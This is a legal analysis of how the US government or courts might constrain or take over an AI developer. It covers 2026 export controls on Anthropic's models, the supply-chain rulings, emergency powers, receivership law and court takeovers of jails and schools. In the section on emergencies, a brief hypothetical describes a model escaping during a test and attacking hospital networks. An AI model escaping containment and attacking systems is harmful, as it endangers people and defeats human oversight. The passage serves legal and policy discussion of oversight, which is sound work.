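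It is doubtful that either covers remote access, in which a user sends a question to a model on Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back but never receives the model. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had told companies in three published opinions that remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the department's rules, under which "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it.

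Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models rather than particular answers. The objections therefore look stronger, though no court ruled on them. A customer called Legion sued on June 23. Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos on June 26 and withdrew all the controls on June 30, after working with Anthropic on its concerns. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion then dropped its case.

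For 18 days, the government had a great deal of influence over Anthropic but did not run any part of it. Commerce told the company what it could not do without a licence. Anthropic's managers decided to switch the models off, its engineers did so, and no official gained authority to instruct them. In practice, such influence can come close to control, because a company that wants its product back online has a strong reason to accept the government's suggestions. But the company can also refuse them and keep the product offline, or go to court.

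Export controls would also do little about the developer in the running example, because they would not stop American staff from testing an unreleased model on a badly isolated system in California. They might even remove some of the foreign researchers who know how to fix the system, a risk Rozenshtein raises about controls on Anthropic's employees.

### What courts decided in the Anthropic disputes

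Two courts ruled in 2026 in the supply chain dispute between the government and Anthropic, which concerned whether the government could refuse to buy from the company and how far it could make others do the same. Neither court decided whether the executive can take over an AI company.

The closest ruling came from Judge Rita Lin in California on August 27. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This claimed much less power than running the company, but the government's lawyers still conceded that no statute allowed it, and Lin held the order unlawful. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process.

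Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every federal agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. The ruling does little to weaken *Youngstown* as a protection against seizures, since choosing not to use a supplier's product is very different from taking over the supplier.

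On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the military's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. The statute in Lin's case required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The appeals court applied a different statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority did not think this required a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about things like foreign sabotage. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request in November.

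The D.C. Circuit's decision somewhat helps the executive, because it shows that judges may read a national security statute broadly. But that statute expressly granted a power to exclude a supplier, and the judges disagreed only about when it applied. A president who wanted to install a manager at Anthropic would have no such express power.

### Could an emergency change the answer?

Chief Justice Fred Vinson made the best case for a wider power in his *Youngstown* dissent. He argued that a president in a crisis must be able to keep things going until Congress can act, and that earlier presidents had done so. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, seized an aircraft factory shut down by a strike in June 1941, six months before the United States entered World War II.

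The argument is stronger for some AI emergencies than it was for steel. If a model escaped during a test and started attacking hospital networks, and the developer's managers refused to shut it down, Congress could not pass a law in time. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court held that Abraham Lincoln did not have to wait for Congress before resisting an armed rebellion, and a president might argue that a large enough cyberattack calls for the same freedom. A judge would be very unlikely to order officials to reconnect the servers during the attack.

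But Truman also faced a war and a deadline, and he lost in *Youngstown*. In *Learning Resources*, the government asked the Court to treat emergency statutes more generously, and Roberts, writing for three justices, refused. He quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noted that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA were still in effect, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier.

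The emergency argument also justifies much less than a receivership. It might support cutting off a dangerous model for a few hours or days. A receiver could take months to rebuild a company's testing programme, which would give Congress time to legislate and the government time to go to court. Even in the first few hours, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, if necessary without hearing from the company first.

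## Can a court appoint a receiver using only its general powers?

A federal court can appoint a receiver under its general powers, but only to make another remedy work. In the running example, the government would first have to win that remedy, most likely an injunction, and its case for a receiver would be much stronger once the company had disobeyed the injunction. The main reason for doubt is that federal judges have usually put receivers over private companies to protect money or property, whereas a receiver over AI testing would be there to prevent accidents.

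### A receiver needs another remedy to support

In 1921 a Norwegian named Hanssen asked a federal court in Delaware to put the Pusey & Jones Company into receivership, saying it was insolvent and owed him money on promissory notes. He had not yet won a judgment for the debt and had no claim on any particular property, but the judge appointed receivers before the company could respond. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Pusey & Jones Co. v. Hanssen* (1923). Justice Louis Brandeis called a receiver "merely an ancillary and incidental remedy", meaning one that supports another remedy. A receiver can keep property safe until a court decides who should have it, but Hanssen had no right to the property yet, so there was no other remedy for a receiver to support.

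The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Gordon v. Washington* (1935). Pennsylvania's banking secretary had taken over a failed trust company and was managing two pools of mortgages. Two investors sued in federal court, asking for receivers and almost nothing else, and the judge appointed them. The Supreme Court dismissed both suits, holding that a receivership is "not an end in itself." It added that even a plaintiff with a good claim must plainly show that the property is threatened with loss or injury that a receiver would prevent.

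The U.S. Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Kelleam v. Maryland Casualty Co.* (1941). An insurer that had guaranteed an estate's administrator wanted a receiver to hold the property while the heirs fought over it. The Court held that the lower court should have refused because the insurer had no present claim of its own.

To have a receiver appointed, the government must therefore identify a law that the company has broken or is about to break, not just show that the company is dangerous. It must also ask for a remedy that a court of equity can give. SB 53's penalty clause would not be enough, because it provides only for money penalties. A receiver might help collect an unpaid penalty, but the order to isolate the test systems would have to rest on other law, such as public nuisance.

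*Pusey* also gives a state with a helpful receivership statute a reason to sue in its own courts. Hanssen had relied on a Delaware statute that allowed receivers for insolvent companies, but the Supreme Court held that a state statute could not add to the remedies available in federal court. The company can also give up its objection to a receiver by consenting to one or by failing to object in time.

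The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 66. Receivers* (2010) does not set out when a judge should appoint a receiver, so the test comes from past cases. The rule does require a receiver to manage an estate in line with historical practice or a local rule. It also allows a case with a receiver to be dismissed only by court order, so the government and the company could not end the receivership through a private settlement alone. The rule's wording was the same in August 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Rule 66. Receivers*.

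### The tobacco trust

The most useful early case for an AI regulator is *United States v. American Tobacco* (1911), because it involved a rich private company that was breaking a regulatory law. American Tobacco and its affiliates had bought or driven out most of their competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the whole group violated the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, which does not mention receivers.

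The justices considered immediately barring the group from interstate trade by injunction until it complied, or appointing a receiver to take charge of all its American assets and sell or rearrange them until the violation ended. They rejected both remedies for the time being because an injunction could have cut off the supply of tobacco and raised prices, and a receivership could have harmed the public and ruined innocent investors.

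Instead, they gave the lower court six months, with a possible extension of 60 days, to work out a plan for breaking up the group. If that failed, the lower court would be required to impose either the trade ban or a receiver. It never had to choose between them, because on November 16, 1911, the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York (1911) approved a reorganisation.

American Tobacco is strong evidence that a court can appoint a receiver for a solvent company, and that it can do so to end a violation of law as well as to protect assets for creditors. It is weaker evidence that a receiver could run an AI laboratory day to day, because the receiver's main job would have been to break up the group. The Court first gave the company a deadline, even though it considered the company a ruthless lawbreaker, and a modern judge would probably do the same for an AI developer.

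### How agencies got receivers from laws about injunctions

Many federal statutes let an agency ask a court for an injunction but do not mention a receiver. *Porter v. Warner Holding Co.* (1946) helped agencies seek remedies that a statute does not name. A wartime price-control law let the government seek an injunction "or other order" against violators, and officials wanted a landlord to refund illegal rents as well as stop charging them. The Supreme Court held that a judge could order the refunds. It reasoned that when Congress lets an agency sue in a court of equity, the judge can use all of that court's usual powers unless the statute clearly takes some away. The Court added that those powers are broader when the public interest is at stake.

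*Porter* gives some support to the argument that "other order requiring compliance" in the FRONTIER Act includes an order appointing a receiver. But *Porter* concerned an order to refund rent, which is a much smaller step than making a company give up control.

The SEC used this reasoning against two Indiana businessmen, Earl Bullock and F. Ray Bess. In September 1961 they asked the agency's Chicago office whether they could sell stakes in a pool of securities without registering as a mutual fund. The SEC told them they would have to register. The following month they started a very similar scheme anyway, through a company called Kellco. Insiders could buy its shares for $1 each, while the public paid $10 to $14. Bullock and Bess also published a balance sheet that hid the business's losses.

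In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Keller Corporation* (1963), the Seventh Circuit held that evidence of fraud and mismanagement was enough to justify appointing a receiver. The SEC had sued on November 30, 1962. Kellco's board voted a week later to start dissolving the company, but the judge still appointed a receiver. Bullock and Bess appealed, arguing that a court could do so only if a company was insolvent or its mismanagement was continuing. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument and found it "hardly conceivable" that people under an injunction against fraud should stay in control. It let the receiver run the business as well as guard its assets.

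*Keller* is imperfect authority for a court with no statutory power to appoint a receiver. The Investment Company Act, one of the statutes in the case, expressly allowed a court to appoint a trustee over an unregistered fund, and the Seventh Circuit relied on that power as well as the court's general powers. *SEC v. S & P National* (1966) has the same limitation, because the trial judge appointed a receiver under both the same provision and the court's inherent power, according to the opinion on Justia.

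The Fifth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. First Financial Group of Texas* (1981) is better authority, because the provisions the SEC was enforcing mentioned only injunctions. First Financial had sold packages of student loans to five institutions and promised to buy them back, but never put the loans into safekeeping as agreed. The trial judge found that the firm could easily hide its assets and that the defendants had repeatedly missed depositions and hearings. The appeals court called a receiver a "well-established equitable remedy" in SEC cases. The receiver's instructions included preventing further violations, which is closer to what the government would want at an AI company.

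The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, built a similar practice on section 13(b) of its own statute, which also mentions only injunctions. Venable's *Eleventh Circuit Says FTC Can Seek Asset Freezes and Receivership* (2023) describes receivers as routine in FTC cases before 2021. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Rincon Management Services, LLC* (2011), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California put a temporary receiver over seven debt-collection companies before hearing from them. Some orders, including the FTC's *AccelDebt TRO*, also cite the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders that support their jurisdiction.

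Courts have often found that a power to grant injunctions includes a power to appoint receivers. But the companies in the SEC and FTC cases were accused of cheating people, and their managers could have moved the money before trial. An AI developer that tests carelessly may have honest managers who would not move its money. Its lawyers would have good grounds to argue that the SEC and FTC cases addressed a different problem.

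### Four Supreme Court decisions that narrowed equity

Since 1999 the Supreme Court has become stricter about what judges can do under their equity powers. Some of the reasoning in its four main decisions on the subject could be used against a new kind of receivership, although none of them abolished receivers.

**Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund (1999).** Investors sued a Mexican company over unpaid notes and persuaded a judge to freeze its assets before trial. The Supreme Court held that federal judges had no such power in an ordinary suit for money, because the English chancery court did not have it in 1789, when Congress created the lower federal courts. For receivers, this historical test is a bigger concern than the holding itself. The holding has little direct effect on them, because chancery did appoint receivers and a government that wants safer testing is not an unsecured creditor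 trying to secure a debt.

In **Liu v. SEC (2020)**, the Supreme Court let the SEC continue taking wrongdoers' profits under a law allowing it to seek "equitable relief" for investors, but only within traditional limits. The SEC generally had to take only net profits and return them to victims. The decision gives fairly good support for appointing receivers, which are a much more traditional remedy. It also suggests that a judge who relies on tradition to appoint a receiver has to accept the traditional limits on that remedy.

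**AMG Capital v. FTC (2021)** weakened the old practice more than any other decision. The Court held unanimously that section 13(b) did not let the FTC obtain money such as refunds, as Bloomberg Law's *AMG Holding Still Has FTC Scrambling as Footing Shifts* (2024) reports. The statute authorised injunctions, but the Court did not read that as authorising every other equitable remedy, so agencies can no longer rely on *Porter* as freely as before.

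*AMG* affects receivers through the rule in *Pusey*, although the case was not about them. If a court cannot order refunds, it does not need a receiver to protect the money for them. A receiver who makes a company obey an injunction is easier to justify, because *AMG* did not take away the court's power to issue injunctions and treated section 13(b) as a way to stop future violations.

In **Trump v. CASA** (2025), the Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people outside the case. A receivership over one developer that is a party to the suit does not have this problem. But the majority again looked to the remedies available in 1789, and found none similar enough to a universal injunction.

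A lot depends on how close the historical match has to be. Courts of equity plainly used receivers to take charge of property, but the company wins if the match must be to people appointed to supervise dangerous research for the public's protection. The government could point out that nineteenth-century federal courts ran whole railways through receivers, which involved plenty of technical work and some danger. *Gordon* also defined federal equity as the old English principles "as they have been developed in the federal courts", which leaves room for change. The company would reply that the railway receivers mostly served creditors. The government's reading seems better for a receiver with narrow powers, but after *CASA* the government can't assume a court will accept it.

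### What lower courts have done since

Courts have so far upheld receiverships, although they have examined the legal basis more closely. In a case against Steven Dorfman and six companies, the Eleventh Circuit (2023) considered an FTC receivership that a judge had granted under section 13(b) before *AMG*. The court kept the receiver in place under section 19 of the same statute, which allows relief "necessary to redress injury to consumers", according to Baker McKenzie's *US Court of Appeals holds that Supreme Court's AMG Capital holding does*. The ruling helps the FTC but is less useful to an agency without a provision like section 19.

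The Fifth Circuit has been stricter about scope. Timothy Barton, a Texas property developer whom the SEC accused of fraud, successfully challenged a receivership that covered every company he controlled. The appeals court held that the judge should have included a company only after finding that it had received or benefited from the investors' money. The SEC then asked for a new receivership over 82 entities and got one over 54 (Fifth Circuit, 2025).

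That second order survived an appeal. The Fifth Circuit uses a three-part test: a clear need to protect a party's interest in property, no adequate milder remedy, and benefits that outweigh the burdens. 600 Camp's *Receivership, affirmed* (2025) lists Barton's continued spending of investors' money after the SEC sued him among the evidence of need. In the running example, the government would have difficulty meeting the first part of the test because it has no property interest in the company's test systems.

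Barton asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025), a group that litigates against what it sees as government overreach, supported him. It argued first that the statute allowing "equitable relief" for investors does not authorise receivers at all. This reading is hard to reconcile with the long history of receivers as an equitable remedy. Its second argument relied on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which controls who may choose federal officers. If a receiver is such an officer, a judge would need Congress's permission to appoint one.

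The usual answer to the second argument is that a receiver works temporarily on one case and is not that sort of officer. This answer may be less convincing when the receiver spends years deciding which AI experiments are safe, especially if the company is solvent and there is no estate to wind up. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026) treated Barton's case as a simple question of whether the judge had abused his discretion.

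### Why a broken order makes the case stronger

If the government asks for a receiver before the court has issued any order, it has to argue that its statute or the court's general power authorizes one. Once the company has violated an injunction, the court can act to protect its own judgment. Federal courts have long had the power to protect their judgments, whether or not the agency's statute mentions receivers.

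The Fourth Circuit's *FTC v. Andris Pukke* (2024) shows the difference in practice. Andris Pukke and two associates ran a real estate scam that violated a permanent injunction from an earlier fraud case. The trial judge ordered them to pay $120.2 million under the FTC's statute, held them in contempt for the same harm, froze their assets and appointed a receiver. After *AMG*, the appeals court removed the money judgment to the extent it rested on section 13(b). It affirmed everything else, including the receivership, because the defendants had also violated a court order and *AMG* did not protect them from contempt.

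Contempt proceedings also led to a receivership in a case against Ted Cain and his businesses, whom a jury had found liable for more than $32 million under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. An appeal halved the judgment, and the defendants then moved assets to avoid paying. The government asked the judge to hold them in contempt, and he appointed a receiver, citing the court's "inherent equitable authority" among other grounds. The Fifth Circuit (2026) described the appointment without suggesting that *CASA*, decided more than seven months earlier, had removed that authority.

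Both cases were still about money. *Local 28 of the Sheet Metal Workers v. EEOC* (1986) is closer to a targeted receivership. A New York union had spent years resisting court orders to stop excluding non-white workers, and a judge appointed an administrator with broad powers to supervise its compliance. The Supreme Court upheld the appointment, partly because of the union's record of resistance. The union was a private organisation, the administrator dealt with one of its functions, and the purpose was not to preserve assets. But union admissions are easier to supervise than research on AI models, and the union's officers kept their jobs.

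Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure may give a court a simpler option than a receivership. If a party fails to perform a specific act that a judgment requires, the judge can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. For example, an outside contractor could disconnect the test machines and install new network controls. Rule 70 suits a one-time job better than ongoing testing, so the government would need a receiver only if the company was likely to undo the work or keep building new systems that violated the order.

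To obtain a receiver through civil contempt, the government generally needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one that *First Financial* applied to an SEC injunction. The order must also have been clear, and under Rule 65(d) an injunction has to be specific and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. A company can defend itself by showing that it could not comply, which might be true for some kinds of AI safety work. Because civil contempt is meant to secure obedience, a receiver would normally have to leave once the company was complying and seemed likely to continue.

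### Applying the conditions to the running example

The developer has failed twice to isolate its systems for testing unreleased models, and the government now wants a receiver over testing. The conditions that a federal judge would probably apply look like this:

| Condition | The developer in the running example |
|---|---|
| The government has a valid claim for another remedy | Met, because the court has already granted an injunction |
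| The order was specific | Met if it named the systems and the connections to remove |
| Strong evidence shows that the company disobeyed | Probably met, since network records should show any connection |
| Milder measures have failed or clearly would | Uncertain until the court has tried heavy daily fines |
| A receiver would prevent a real harm | Likely on the facts, but the harm is not to property in the usual sense |
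| The benefits outweigh the burdens | Depends on how narrow the receiver's powers are |

The request would be most likely to fail at first on the condition about milder measures. The company has had a second chance, but a judge who appointed a receiver without first trying a fine of several million dollars a day or a contractor under Rule 70 would risk reversal. The government's best evidence would be that the company had paid the fines and still not complied, or that its safety staff had tried to comply and other managers had overruled them.

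The company's main argument would be that *Gordon* and the Barton case require a threat to property, and that a risk of escaped AI models is a matter for regulators. The government could answer that an escaped model might damage other people's computers, which are property, but the receiver would not hold those computers. Its better answer is that courts developed those tests for cases about who should have an asset. In a contempt case the court is trying to get its order obeyed, and *American Tobacco* and *Local 28* both support outside control for that purpose. This argument should succeed more often than not, but no Supreme Court decision settles whether it applies to safety failures at a private company.

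A receiver limited to test systems would be much less burdensome than the one the Court hesitated to impose on the tobacco trust. Customers could keep using the company's existing models, and shareholders would keep a working business. Delays to new models would still cost money, and the company would be ready with figures to show the court how much. The judge could reduce that cost by letting the receiver approve or stop connections but not choose which experiments to run, and by setting a date to review whether the receiver was still needed.

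If the government had asked for the same receiver on the first day of the case, it would very likely have lost. It could not have shown that the developer had broken an order or that fines had failed, and it would have had to rely on fraud cases that don't resemble its own. It should therefore draft the first injunction with a possible contempt hearing in mind, listing the machines, the permitted connections and the deadline.

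## What happened when American courts took over single failing public bodies?

American judges have taken control of a high school, a city's public housing and a small number of jails and prisons, usually after the officials in charge had disobeyed court orders for years. The older takeovers slowly brought some real improvements. The recent ones, at a Mississippi county jail and on New York's Rikers Island, have so far changed little.

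No statute named a receiver for any of the five bodies in the table. The judges relied on their equitable power and on their authority to enforce orders that officials had already broken.

| Body | What the court's appointee controlled | Period | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Boston High School | The whole school | 1975–1978 | Calmer, though many white families had left the city's schools |
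| Boston Housing Authority | The whole authority | 1980–1984 | Better management, uneven rebuilding |
| California prisons | Medical care only | Since 2006 | Fewer preventable deaths and a gradual handover |
| Hinds County jail, Mississippi | Daily operations, but not the budget | Since October 2025 | Severe staff shortages and further deaths |
| New York City jails, including Rikers Island | Reforms needed to meet court orders | Since January 2026 | Better staffing data, but violence persists |

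### Two takeovers in Boston

In 1974 a federal judge, W. Arthur Garrity, found that Boston's elected School Committee had deliberately kept black and white pupils apart, and ordered it to desegregate the schools. At South Boston High School, in a mostly white neighbourhood, crowds attacked the buses that brought black pupils in, and state police patrolled the corridors. In late 1975 the black families who had brought the case asked Garrity to close the school. He held hearings, visited the school twice and in December put it into receivership instead.

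Garrity chose receivers from within the school system, first its area superintendent and later the superintendent for the whole city. The receiver ran the school under Garrity's orders instead of the School Committee's. Garrity also had the headmaster and other administrators transferred, and asked for plans to repair the building and integrate school life.

The First Circuit upheld the receivership in *Morgan v. McDonough* (1976). No statute provided for one, but the court reasoned that more injunctions and contempt hearings would only lead to further confrontation and delay, and that a judge enforcing an existing order could go beyond those remedies. The receivership ended in 1978. The school had become calmer under a new headmaster, but many white families had left Boston's public schools by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm the receiver caused.

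The city's public housing followed a similar course in the state courts. Tenants sued the Boston Housing Authority in 1975 over flats that violated the state's sanitary code. Judge Paul Garrity of the Boston Housing Court (a different Garrity) first appointed a master, a court official who investigates and advises, and in 1977 approved a consent decree. The authority failed to carry it out, and in 1979 he ordered a receivership, remarking that a private landlord with the same record would have been out of business or in jail.

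In *Perez v. Boston Housing Authority* (1980), Massachusetts' highest court upheld a housing judge's takeover of the authority. State law provided for receivers over individual rental buildings with code violations, but not over a public authority, so the judge relied on general equitable powers. The receiver, Lewis Spence, ran the authority in place of its board for more than four years. He reopened empty flats and won state and federal money to rebuild some of the worst estates.

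The rebuilding had mixed results. In *Reclaiming Public Housing* (2002), the planning scholar Lawrence Vale compared three of the estates. Commonwealth became a widely admired success, Franklin Field continued to struggle, and West Broadway fell somewhere in between. The same authority oversaw all three, so new management at the top was not enough to ensure success.

### California's prison doctors

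California's case is the best example of a takeover limited to one function. Prisoners sued in 2001, alleging medical care so poor that it violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The state settled in 2002 and promised to overhaul care a few prisons at a time. It fell badly behind, and a second agreed order in 2004, partly about the competence of prison doctors, did not solve the problem.

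In October 2005, Judge Thelton Henderson explained in *Plata v. Schwarzenegger* why he would appoint a receiver. He found that, on average, a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days. The first receiver, Robert Sillen, took over in April 2006 with all of the corrections secretary's powers over medical care, including hiring, contracts and spending. He could also ask the judge to waive state laws that hindered his work.

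The civil rights law behind the suit does not mention receivers. Neither does the Prison Litigation Reform Act (PLRA), a 1996 statute that limits what federal courts may order in prison cases. The PLRA regulates "special masters", who hold hearings and prepare findings for a judge. California argued that these rules had abolished prison receivers, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2010.

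According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown v. Plata* (2011), reviewers counted 66 preventable or possibly preventable deaths in 2006, 68 in 2007, 66 in 2008 and 46 in 2009. The number began to fall only after the receivership had been running for more than two and a half years.

Overcrowding was a large part of the reason. The prisons held nearly twice as many people as they were designed to hold, and the receiver could not release anyone. A special three-judge panel had to order the state to reduce the population to 137.5% of design capacity, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 2011.

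California began to regain control of prison medical care in 2015, one prison at a time, starting with Folsom. But the receivership was still active in October 2025, according to The Marshall Project's *Rare Oversight Begins at Hinds County’s Raymond Detention Center in Mississippi* (2025).

### Seven factors, applied to a Mississippi jail

Henderson drew a list of seven factors from earlier cases, and other judges have since adopted it. Judge Carlton Reeves used the list in 2022 to decide what to do about the Raymond Detention Center, the main adult jail in Hinds County, Mississippi.

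The US Department of Justice had sued the county in 2016 under the Civil Rights of Institutionalized Persons Act. The Act lets the department seek "such equitable relief as may be appropriate" against state and local institutions but does not mention receivers. The county agreed to a 64-page consent decree that year but achieved lasting compliance with only one of its 92 requirements. It avoided a contempt finding by agreeing to a second order in January 2020.

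Seven detainees died in 2021. When Reeves threatened contempt and a receivership that November, the county asked for time until July 2022, and then in January asked him to end or modify the decree. He held the county in contempt twice in early 2022, cut the decree down to what the Constitution required, and still gave the county until July. Reeves, in *United States v. Hinds County* (2022), then went through the factors:

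1. **Grave and immediate harm.** Gangs ran one of the three housing areas, A-Pod, and a list of recently seized contraband included 67 homemade knives.
2. **Failure of milder measures.** Reeves thought fines would be useless because the county had already spent millions on the jail without fixing it. Closing it would be more drastic than a receivership. He even considered making the county's leaders spend a week in the jail, but thought this too extreme, "at least, at present."
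3. **Whether more orders would bring only confrontation and delay.** The county had taken years over tasks as simple as providing tables and chairs, and the court's monitor had paid for a policy consultant out of her own budget.
4. **Lack of leadership.** Officials blamed their predecessors, the pandemic and the monitor. The county's governing board was busy fighting over who was its president.
5. **Bad faith.** Reeves made no finding of it, and did not need one.
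6. **Waste.** Detainees broke locks and doors soon after the county repaired them, because there were too few guards to stop them. The county was also paying a part-time jail administrator $12,000 a month.
7. **Whether a receiver could do better, fairly quickly.** Reeves admitted that this was hard to judge, but believed that steady progress was possible.

Reeves quoted an earlier decision that the most significant of these factors is whether any other remedy is likely to succeed, and most of his evidence addressed it. He said much less about whether a receiver would succeed, beyond expressing "cautious optimism" about some of the candidates. This is a weakness in the method, because the record in a contempt case naturally contains years of evidence about the existing managers' failures and almost none about their replacement.

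The consent decree also covered a lower-security jail, the Work Center, which improved so much that Reeves released it from federal supervision. The question about milder measures matters because the county could evidently carry out a court order in a more manageable building, even though it failed at Raymond.

### What the appeals court allowed

Hinds County appealed, and the Fifth Circuit put the receivership on hold. It ruled in October 2024 and issued a revised opinion in February 2025. Judge Clement wrote in *United States v. Hinds County Board of Supervisors* (2024) that the receivership was an appropriate sanction for contempt, given the county's repeated failures, and that Reeves had not abused his discretion in applying the seven factors. But the court rejected two aspects of the receiver's powers.

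The court struck down the receiver's power to set the jail's annual budget and control related matters such as salaries and benefits. It objected that a receiver with this power could ignore the financial limits that bound the county's elected supervisors, which went further than the PLRA allows. The lack of an end date made the intrusion worse.

The appeals court also required separate findings for each of the receiver's duties. It wanted Reeves to explain why the receiver needed each power and whether a narrower set would be enough. Under the PLRA, an order must be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary to correct the violation and be the least intrusive way of doing so. The judge must also give substantial weight to any harm to public safety. Reeves had left this test out of his original orders. He added it in January 2023 in *United States v. Hinds County* (U.S. District Court for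 the Southern District of Mississippi, 2023), but without any new analysis.

Reeves redefined the receiver's powers in June 2025. Wendell France, a former jail administrator from Baltimore, took operational control on October 1, according to Our Tupelo's *Federal receiver to take control of Hinds County jail Oct. 1*. By then, Reeves's first order for a takeover was over three years old. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* had described the original plan as a "targeted receivership". That term fits the final version better, since France runs one jail and does not control its budget.

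### A receiver without a budget

The loss of the budget power matters because the jail's biggest problem is a shortage of staff. Monitors who visited between April and June 2025 reported that it needed nearly 250 people to run its two remaining housing areas, but the county had budgeted for 71, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Raymond Detention Center to be overseen by federal receiver, court orders* (2025). France can manage the guards he has and try to recruit more, but under the Fifth Circuit's ruling Reeves cannot let him set their pay.

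In February 2026 France told the court that staffing was "woeful" and that the jail could never meet constitutional standards without more staff. Eight people died there in 2025, mostly before he took over, and at least four more had died by early May 2026, as Bedillion and Henry report in *Voting Rights Upheaval Casts Shadow Over Mississippi Redistricting Case* (2026).

An 18-year-old detainee was killed on July 3, two days after he arrived. *Teen stomped to death in Mississippi jail, coroner says* (Mississippi Today, 2026) describes a video of the attack that circulated on social media. A week later, officials told the court that overcrowding, staffing and the building's condition were still problems (Mennefield, 2026, *Hinds County leaders say detention center faces overcrowding, staffing shortages*).

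France also depends on people outside the jail. In a letter obtained by The Marshall Project (2025), he told the district attorney that he could not fix the jail while it was full of people with no way to get to court. In August 2026 prosecutors and public defenders asked a county judge to release about three dozen people held on nonviolent charges without an indictment. The judge insisted on a separate request for each person. The lawyers eventually filed 19 and he granted 13, which made little difference with roughly 200 people held without indictments, according to La Nación's *A rare push to release jail detainees in Hinds County, Mississippi*.

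It would be unfair to blame France for all of this, because he had been in charge for only 14 months and the jail had also got worse while the appeal kept him out. The county closed A-Pod, the most dangerous area, but the monitors found conditions in the other two pods had "significantly deteriorated" since 2022. A court that delays a takeover can't assume the institution will stay the same in the meantime.

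### Rikers Island

Detainees began the New York case in 2011 with a class action over guards' use of force. The city settled in 2015 and agreed to many reforms under a court-appointed monitor. As in California, the suit rested on constitutional rights, and no statute mentioned a receiver. In November 2024, Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt for violating 18 provisions of court orders.

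The city wanted Swain to give its own correction commissioner more authority. She refused, but did not appoint a full receiver either. In May 2025 she chose a remediation manager who would work closely with the city's correction department, Law360 reports. The manager answers directly to the court and may take "all necessary" action to end the constitutional violations, according to New England Public Media's *Former Vermont corrections commissioner appointed to oversee Rikers Island jail* (2026).

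Swain appointed Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prison system, in January 2026. El Diario NY's *Nombran a nuevo gerente de remediación de Rikers Island* (2026) reports that his authority exceeds the commissioner's, and that Swain has indicated the city could lose all control of its jails if he fails. An order in March set out his powers and an indicative term of seven years.

Deml filed a 33-page action plan in July, covering staffing, internal investigations and staff discipline. He wrote that violence remained "pervasive" and that unconstitutional conditions persisted. IBTimes UK's *'Mayor for All New Yorkers' Mamdani Visits Rikers for World Cup* reports that on one visit his team found a housing unit full of smoke from fires detainees had set, with people pounding on their cell doors.

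The monitor, Steve Martin, became much more critical in the autumn, telling Swain in early September that the department was "actively engaging in efforts to evade transparency". The accusation surprised people who follow the jails, because the city had a new mayor and a reform-minded commissioner whose approach Martin had earlier praised, as Kost explains in *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (2026).

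On September 30 the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026) found that constitutional violations persisted and "in some cases, may have worsened." Officers abandoned their posts and left cell doors unsecured, and the department could not reliably determine where all its staff were assigned. The monitoring team also criticised the department for trying too many initiatives at once, and told it to concentrate on leadership, staff deployment, security and supervision.

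A further report in November described the pace of reform as "glacial". It also revealed that officers in one high-security unit had been strip-searching detainees whenever they moved between their cells and the dayroom, under a July 2023 memo that went beyond the department's own policy. The department should have consulted Martin before adopting the practice, but he learned of the memo only in October 2026, according to *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026). The department agreed to rescind the memo after Martin and Deml objected. In December, Martin was still warning of an "ongoing risk of harm", according to *An ‘ongoing risk of harm’ on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor* (Lau, 2026).

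Deml's team has made some progress. By September, it and a consultant had nearly finished the first phase of a staffing analysis and had learned things about how the department deployed its officers that the department had not known. The work is slow and basic, but a manager needs it before reorganising anything. The strip-search memo is more worrying, because if a monitor with court-ordered access can miss a written policy for three years, a new manager could easily miss informal practices.

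Deml has had less than a year, so it is too early to say whether Swain's compromise will fail. But Swain chose a collaborative manager on the assumption that the department would cooperate, and Martin's September letter is evidence against that assumption.

### How much do takeovers achieve?

There are too few cases for useful statistics. By mid-2022, judges had transferred control of American prisons and jails only about eight times, according to Hernandez Stroud of the Brennan Center, quoted in ABC News' *Court confirms federal takeover of a Mississippi jail*. The Marshall Project put the figure at about a dozen in 2025.

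Judges take over only very bad institutions, and only after years of failed orders, so comparing these institutions with ordinary jails would make receivers look worse than they are. Comparing results with the year before the takeover could overstate their effect, because judges tend to act after an exceptionally bad year and the next one might have been better anyway. In California, it is also difficult to separate the effect of the receiver's work from the effect of having fewer prisoners.

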